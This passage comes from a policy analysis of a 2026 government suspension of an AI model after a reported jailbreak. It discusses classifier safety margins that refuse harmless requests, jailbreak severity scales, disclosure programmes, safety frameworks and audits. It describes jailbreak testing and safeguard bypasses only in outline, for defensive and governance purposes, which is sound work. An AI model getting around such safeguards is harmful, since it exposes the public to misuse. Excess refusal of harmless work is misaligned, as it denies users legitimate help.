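Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration that Fable 5 had written.

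If these results are right, shutting down Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique, since an attacker could have quickly switched to another model. The harm from a failed safeguard depends on how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. The Record points out that the government placed no comparable restrictions on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which also raises a question of fairness.

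But the comparison covers only the tasks in the report, which were easy enough for much weaker models to do. If a schoolchild and a professional mathematician both get full marks on a long division test, the result doesn't show which of them could solve a harder problem. Officials feared the technique would work on harder problems too.

Someone could test this by using Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with, say, 50 tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 completed none, the safeguards would have held where they matter most, but if it completed 40, the officials would have been right and the easy tasks would have hidden the problem. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its post includes no results from such a test.

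### The safety margin

The design of Anthropic's safeguards helps explain how a jailbreak can be real and still do little harm. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous requests that could serve attack or defence. They also block some requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

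The safety margin consists of harmless requests that a model refuses because they are close to dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets an answer within this margin bypasses the model's rules but doesn't produce dangerous help. Widening the margin makes the model safer, but it also leads to more jailbreaks because the model refuses more harmless requests that users want answered.

A government that treats a jailbreak by itself as evidence of danger can end up judging a more cautious developer to be less safe. Suppose two developers block the same 60 dangerous kinds of request, and one also blocks 40 harmless kinds as a safety margin. Tricking the cautious developer's model into doing one of those 40 tasks counts as a jailbreak. The other developer's model does the task for anyone who asks, so there is nothing to report. The cautious developer ends up with more jailbreaks, even though its protection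 against dangerous requests is the same or better. A government that responded to the number of jailbreaks would encourage developers to forbid less.

Anthropic claims that the Amazon technique fits this pattern, but its own categories only partly support the claim. It lists finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which is closer to a clearly harmful request than to the safety margin. Yet it calls the reported jailbreaks minor, and says that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach into ambiguous behaviour. Moussouris argued, as The Record reports, that defenders find and fix flaws every day and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse for them. She is probably right, but a list of flaws is equally useful to an attacker who gets it first. "Ambiguous" therefore seems a better description than Anthropic's phrase, "routine defensive cybersecurity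 work".

### An export control that reached American users

Export controls restrict goods, software and technical knowledge that could help a foreign military or otherwise threaten national security. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States passes controlled knowledge to a foreign national. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that if access to a model counts as a deemed export, a transfer can take place even when the user and the computers are both in the country. Under the directive, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian student in Ohio use Fable 5 to check her essay.

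Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers behind the letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

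Neither power fit the directive well. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (its trained parameters), as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the directive applied to every foreign national.

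In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues the government's side. He says officials have long applied export controls to software and know-how as well as physical goods, and a powerful model that can both protect and harm is an obvious candidate for them. This is a good argument for some control over such models, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a user who receives an answer has received the technology. A foreign firm that pays an American laboratory to test a metal part learns the result but doesn't acquire the laboratory. But if the model's answer is a working attack program, it is much more like an ordinary export.

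The courts could settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. But a judge might decide that the case no longer matters because the department has lifted the controls.

Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, using a category for newly restricted items. Developers could then check their models against the thresholds before release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the government used a private letter to withdraw a technology globally without warning.

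### Could anyone make a model impossible to jailbreak?

After the shutdown, reporters suggested that the government might accept nothing less than perfect safeguards. The Decoder warned of tough talks if officials insisted on "unhackable" models. Axios wrote that one way out of the dispute was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though it noted that this may be impossible. Neither outlet quotes an official making the demand in those words, so it could have been an opening position in the negotiations or a reporter's impression of one.

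CNAS explains why no developer could promise this. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples covers everything a user might type, so the model will always misjudge some requests. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, although they did find narrower ones. By the 3/n rule, this result rules out a success rate above roughly 0.0015% for independent attempts of the same kind. No number of failed attempts can show that the rate is zero, as a demand for perfection requires.

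A new attack method can also quickly overturn a good test result. UK AISI developed a more powerful automated attack in February 2026, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. FAR.AI's cheaper search, published in July, found none in the same model. CNAS also cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the company reported that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Officials were therefore right that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen, but the company had hardly concealed this, since it had said publicly that no model was immune.

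Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the shutdown took good tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future.

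Many of the signatories work for companies that sell security products, and some of those companies probably use models like Fable 5. The signatories therefore have a commercial reason to want access, but they also know better than most people how attackers work. Anyone with the Amazon report and access to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 could repeat the comparison behind their strongest point, so that point doesn't depend on trusting them.

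Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing. An official could reply that some products should stay off the market until their makers can control them, and that a standard isn't unreasonable just because a developer can't meet it. Amodei himself said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if it defeated protections in areas such as biology, according to The Decoder. This reply supports a very strict limit on jailbreaks that unlock dangerous help, but not shutting down a model over a bypass that unlocks something users can get elsewhere, so the dispute depends on how much the Amazon technique unlocked.

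### The settlement

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners, and exempted a list of them from the licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

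Restoring Mythos 5 before Fable 5 is odd if the jailbreak was the main concern, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The order makes more sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than a model's refusals. A hospital network on the list is identifiable and has something to lose, and the government can remove it from the list, whereas a classifier has to screen millions of unknown users by what they type.

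The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Some attackers would still get through by trying repeatedly, but Anthropic says the responses they get aren't detailed enough to help them. The government therefore accepted a safeguard that sometimes fails, whatever officials may have demanded at first.

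Fable 5 now refuses more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary coding and debugging, beyond those the enlarged margin already blocked. When it refuses, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. If so, the fix may do little to stop a user from getting the same list of flaws, and in practice it gives some programmers a weaker assistant.

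Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's summary of a government body's opinion. It seems hard to reconcile with the directive, because if the old safeguards were that strong, the government had withdrawn a model with some of the best protection available.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic made several commitments for future models:

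- Government partners will get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

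It also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The commitment on early access has no minimum period and leaves open who decides whether a model qualifies. A later dispute could therefore begin the same way, with Anthropic believing it had given enough notice and officials disagreeing.

### What kind of intervention was it?

Transformer concluded that the United States now had a licensing regime in practice, because the government had shown it could and would force a model off the market. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly describes the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. The directive and the disclaimer can legally coexist, though that is little comfort to a developer planning a launch. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on export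 law.

OpenAI's next launch supports this reading. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 returned, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as saying it limited the release at the government's request, as a "short-term step". The company cooperated without a public order, two weeks after seeing what happened to its main competitor. Under a proper licensing system, both companies would at least have known what they had to prove.

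Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that national security requires some discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process" (quoted in Gold). Her criticism holds even if the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, because a government can be right about a danger and still deny a company a fair chance to respond. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed part of her criticism when he told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review, and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

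Some critics worried more about the effect on new products. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". If he is right, we should see developers removing security features or widening their safety margins. The stricter filter on Fable 5 is one example, but it came directly out of the negotiations. It would be better evidence if a company that the government had never contacted made its model less useful to defenders to avoid a similar letter.

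The case for precaution starts with how little officials could know on 12 June. If they thought the public might suddenly be able to find unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and banks, a few weeks without Fable 5 would do little harm by comparison, and they could lift the restriction at any time. One official told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. The executive order had given agencies until 2 July to act on their cyber defences, and the department lifted the controls two days before that deadline. The timing fits this explanation, though the new classifier was also ready by then.

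Officials may also have had reason to fear Mythos, the underlying model. According to TechSpot, which cites The Economist, the head of the NSA gave Senate testimony about Mythos reportedly breaking into the agency's classified systems. Senator Mark Warner disclosed the testimony, and the published account is several steps removed from the test itself. Even if it is accurate, the government would still have needed evidence that the jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the same capabilities as Mythos.

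Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a committee member pressed him on who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. CAISI's first assessment, including its date, would therefore be the most useful document for judging the case for precaution. If CAISI had told the department before 12 June that the technique could unlock Mythos-level abilities, the directive looks defensible. If CAISI already considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, the department either ignored its own experts or had another reason for acting.

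The other reason could have been to put pressure on Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was motivated by safety or by dislike. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A week after the directive, Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat, though he added "a week ago, maybe". Neither remark has much to do with classifiers. As Bove points out, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a government that could switch off its products had considerable leverage.

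OpenAI's restricted launch counts against the idea that the government singled out Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a threat of prosecution. Testing every leading model with the same technique and comparing how officials responded to the results would provide better evidence. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for this kind of evidence on 18 June in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model, whether the department had held all models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision. CNAS recommends a permanent process in which the government would reproduce a reported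 jailbreak and try it on other models before choosing a response. This would have shown before the shutdown whether the capability was unique to one model.

These readings can overlap. Officials may have been sincerely afraid, distrusted Anthropic because of earlier quarrels, and had no procedure requiring them to check whether the fear was justified. Lawfare argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the day of the shutdown, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

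Kessler expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, and described the June order as the framework for now. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. This changes what "voluntary" means in the framework that officials had to design by 1 August. A developer may still decline to give the government 30 days of early access, but it has to consider that a jailbreak found after release could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. The clearest evidence against the licensing reading would be a developer that declined, released a powerful model anyway and heard nothing from the Commerce Department.

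## Who tests AI systems, and who judges how serious a failure is?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in the model, which Anthropic controlled. The department says it relied on the government's own evaluation, but it would have had nothing to evaluate without the two companies. Anthropic also held the records of how people had used the model and employed many of the people who best understood its safeguards.

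Most AI regulators depend on companies for information about their systems. A food inspector can buy a sausage and send it to a laboratory, but an AI inspector who buys a subscription gets only the answers the company's servers return. She can't see how often other users have tried the same trick, how the model behaves without its filters, or which weaknesses the company already knows about.

Companies that make AI models still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. They also choose which tests to run. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and evaluators had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024. Developers didn't have to use the same benchmarks, so buyers often couldn't compare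 their results.

Developers don't have all the evidence either. A company can count how often its model complies with requests for help with hacking, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that the danger also depends on whether criminals would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. In the paper's tests, models used as cybersecurity assistants complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy finding is out of date, but the argument still holds. Judging how serious a jailbreak is takes both a developer's knowledge of what its model will do and an intelligence agency's knowledge of what attackers are trying to do.

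### Four sources of evidence

A regulator can get evidence from developers, government institutes, paid auditors and independent researchers. Their usual positions look like this:

| Source | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models and usage records | None, since a bad result costs it sales | Complete, including the power to say nothing |
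| Government institute | Often early, usually by agreement with the developer | Has nothing to sell, but answers to politicians | Can publish, but may hold results back for security reasons |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The client pays, and can hire someone else next time | Depends on the contract |
| Independent researcher | What any customer gets | Has no client, but may want attention, funding or a job | Free to publish, except after signing a confidentiality agreement |

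The people with the best access to AI systems usually have the most reason to keep quiet, or the least freedom to speak. But even a sceptic should want to read a developer's own tests, because that access is valuable. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in November that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A company that can study long conversations is well placed to notice this.

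Government institutes don't always tell the public much. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK's institute had reported results for five language models without naming them, which made the results useless to anyone choosing between products. In 2026 the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic's summary. Institutes may have to be discreet to get access, because a developer that shares a model voluntarily can refuse next time. The EU AI Office has less need to bargain, since it can now demand information and evaluate a model itself.

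Some organisations belong in more than one row of the table. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments afterwards, and it publishes a leaderboard that ranks OpenAI against its competitors. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Barton-Cooper write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. These disputes suggest that FAR.AI doesn't simply tell developers what they want to hear, but readers of its leaderboard should still know that it also tests models for OpenAI.

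Gray Swan is in a similar position. Its researchers write the tests behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run them on new models and publish every result. iAfrica reports that the company pays for these public evaluations itself but has also developed 12 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. The tracker nevertheless showed an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A tester trying to please Nvidia would be unlikely to have published that figure, but a partner's influence would be harder to detect if the results were close.

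### Anthropic's severity scale

The Fable 5 dispute showed that governments and developers had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

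An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
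- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which they can use their judgement to raise but not to lower. They might raise it because the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

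Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could have found it. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore 0.

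This is a sensible way to measure how much danger one jailbreak adds. It also supports Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, which was that weaker models could find the same flaws. If that comparison was complete, the jailbreak that led to a worldwide shutdown would score at or near zero on the scale Anthropic wrote afterwards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in measuring severity this way, but the principle was sound before the company needed it.

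The rule works less well when many models share a weakness. Imagine five models that will each write a working attack on a water company after the same jailbreak. If the baseline includes what jailbroken rivals can do, each developer can point to the other four, and the jailbreak scores 0 for all five. No developer could protect the water company by fixing only its own model, but if all five did nothing because of the score, the attack would remain available to everyone. A regulator would need a second score that measures the danger if no developer fixes its model.

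Adding the axes together can also give a dangerous technique a lower score than a mild one. In an invented example where each axis runs to 4, a secret technique that gives experts a devastating attack on one flaw, and takes some skill to use, might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A public trick that helps a little with many routine tasks might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the level when a single output is serious enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The ratings of the gravest cases may therefore depend more on the assessor's judgement than on the total score.

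The floor protects against only some kinds of pressure. A company can't calculate a high level and then lower it, but it could still give low scores on the axes used to calculate it. Whoever decides which tools count as already available can also end the assessment at its first step.

Secrecy also affects the score. A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a researcher reports it confidentially, and gets full marks if she publishes it the next day. The increase makes sense because publication makes the jailbreak more dangerous, but it also means a jailbreak is rated lowest while the developer is deciding how urgently to fix it.

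### The CNAS alternative

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, before Anthropic's draft appeared. They overlap with Anthropic's but don't match them exactly.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one subject or across several |
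| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work an attack still takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the difference between a jailbreak that works for one question and one that lasts through a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 went from the first kind to the second within days of its discovery. That change would raise its severity under the CNAS scheme, but under Anthropic's it would do so only if the longer tasks gave attackers new capabilities, worked on more targets or saved them effort.

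The two proposals differ more over who does the scoring. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do it, as part of a permanent process for checking jailbreaks and choosing a response to each. Responses would range from a simple repair to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. The agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

CNAS offers no formula for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to shut a model down. CNAS also proposes that the process authorise public disclosure. However, the NSA gathers intelligence and might sometimes prefer to keep a useful technique secret, while a company might want secrecy to protect its reputation.

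Meanwhile, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own rating framework in November, Kumari reported in *Explained*. Its four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely resemble Anthropic's axes. The Forum invited comments until 21 December. It had a practical reason to want a common scale. In February, its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that every member had named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds for them was difficult.

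### When companies write the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a severity scale owned by AI developers to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which some vendors do. The writer would prefer an established body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and discloses being a founding member of that project. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, NIST and the NSA, so a move to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

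Competition between the companies that wrote the scale gives some protection against one that favours a single company. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5, and Google and Microsoft sell their own models, so none of the three has much reason to accept a scale that favours Anthropic. But they all, Anthropic included, benefit if jailbreaks in general receive low ratings, so none would object to a baseline that made everyone's failures look less serious.

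The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, it measures a flaw's severity in theory, without considering whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or what it would expose in a particular organisation. US government agencies used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines, until the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced them with a method that takes more account of circumstances. A single severity rating for an AI jailbreak has a similar limitation, because the same jailbreak could make a shop's chatbot rude but give an intruder access to a bank's computer systems. The developer who assigns the rating can't know about every place where customers have installed the model.

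Companies should still help to write the scale, because they know whether a jailbreak takes five minutes or a month. But that knowledge gives them no special claim to assign the scores, just as European standards committees can design a test without choosing its pass mark. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale, but they want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, a company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and have to include the decision in published statistics.

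### Researchers without an invitation

A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask it to, and this usually breaks the developer's terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the risk of losing an account or being sued discouraged useful research. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for responsible disclosure. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension.

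The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualified, or offer an independent appeal to anyone whose account they had closed. Both methods are meant to take some control away from developers, which gives developers a reason to resist them.

Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the situation has improved only in places. Testing for harmful outputs still violates usage policies, and because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, existing legal protections may not cover them. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have any.

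In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines, and it points users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They could both be right about different jailbreaks, but a feedback button is unsuitable for explaining how to get weapons advice from a model.

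OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that pay people to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that cover all their findings. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need permission to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether they may tell a competitor that the same technique works on its model. A researcher who found a way to get weapons advice from three developers' models could therefore report it to one developer and have to stay silent while the other two models remained vulnerable.

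Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently from biological ones. Anyone may report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown. The timing supports them, but a better reason is also that a company can patch a published software flaw much faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. Some permanent secrecy about biological jailbreaks is therefore reasonable, but a ban on saying that a jailbreak existed, or on warning another developer, protects the company's reputation more than the public.

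Legal risk may also explain why companies don't answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's dangers could later help prove its developer negligent. If a developer acknowledges a report and an accident follows, the acknowledgment could become evidence against it. This is a reason to change the incentive, for example by giving some legal credit to companies that respond promptly. A general limit on liability would also protect companies that ignored the report.

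Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality terms that expire once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also propose a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from anyone, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each took to respond. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's process, though it still relies on developers to cooperate.

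A clearinghouse would have to secure its database of working jailbreaks, which would be an attractive target for theft. It would also need different deadlines from those for ordinary software, because a patch can fix a software flaw permanently, while a new classifier may stop a jailbreak only until somebody rewrites it. Even so, a clearinghouse would give researchers a better option than staying silent or posting a flaw online, which are their only choices today when a company doesn't answer their report.

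### Do the companies' own promises help?

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

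Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the subject. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers also published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company could identify exactly what it disputed.

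The median total was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51%. This counters the complaint that aviation's standards are too much to ask of a young industry, because every practice needed to reach that score was already in at least one company's framework.

The results on outside scrutiny were especially poor. OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for letting outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse, with 25% each, and both reserved the right to decide whether to allow it. None of the twelve companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference, and all scored zero on that measure.

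There are good reasons not to treat these scores as measures of safety. A company could score badly because its document is short, even if its practices are excellent, or score well on promises it ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. Companies also get credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. Other rankings put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but this one put Meta ahead by a point because Meta's document was more explicit.

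The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the paper that supplied the criteria. Even without favouritism, G42 may have scored well because it took advice from people who share the graders' idea of a good framework. The study is also becoming dated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

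The 18% figure is weak evidence about how safe the companies are, but better evidence of how little outsiders could hold them to. This matters more now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company can therefore reduce its risk of fines by promising less. xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version, which it published after Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

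### Audits, required and promised

An audit could check whether a company keeps its promises, but lawmakers have to decide whether to require one. SB 315 in Illinois makes audits compulsory. Under the 2025 text of California's SB 813, developers could choose to have a state-approved private body certify their models, and certification would help defend them against some lawsuits. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about their conduct.

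By offering legal protection in exchange for certification, SB 813 would give companies a reason to invite scrutiny, which a voluntary scheme needs. But if several bodies could issue certificates, they would compete for customers, and developers would have reason to choose the most lenient. The legal protection would make this worse, because an injured person could lose a case due to a certificate that the developer had paid for. Enrolling auditors would help the public identify bad ones, but it wouldn't establish what auditors should look for.

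The scope of an audit matters as much as whether the law requires it. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised roughly annual third-party reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that executives had held the required meeting and received the required report, but would have no duty to say whether the decision they then made was a bad one.

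On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still lead to some change. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had all scored zero for internal audit in the study of frameworks, and journalists and shareholders can now ask whether they have kept their promise to strengthen controls.

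Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further earlier that month. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. An embedded evaluator could see a warning before managers decided how to respond, whereas an annual auditor would read the managers' account months later.

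*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stronger version for the United States. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks. The company would no longer decide how dangerous its own model was, as it does now under the severity scale and the safety frameworks.

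### Cooperation or capture?

The case for working closely with the industry is mainly practical. UK AISI could attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's public release because Anthropic gave it access. When the government wanted the Amazon technique blocked, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks, which no agency could have done for it. A regulator that treated every developer as a suspect might receive less information, and receive it later and through lawyers. Small institutes also need to learn from the people who build the systems, or they will write tests for outdated models.

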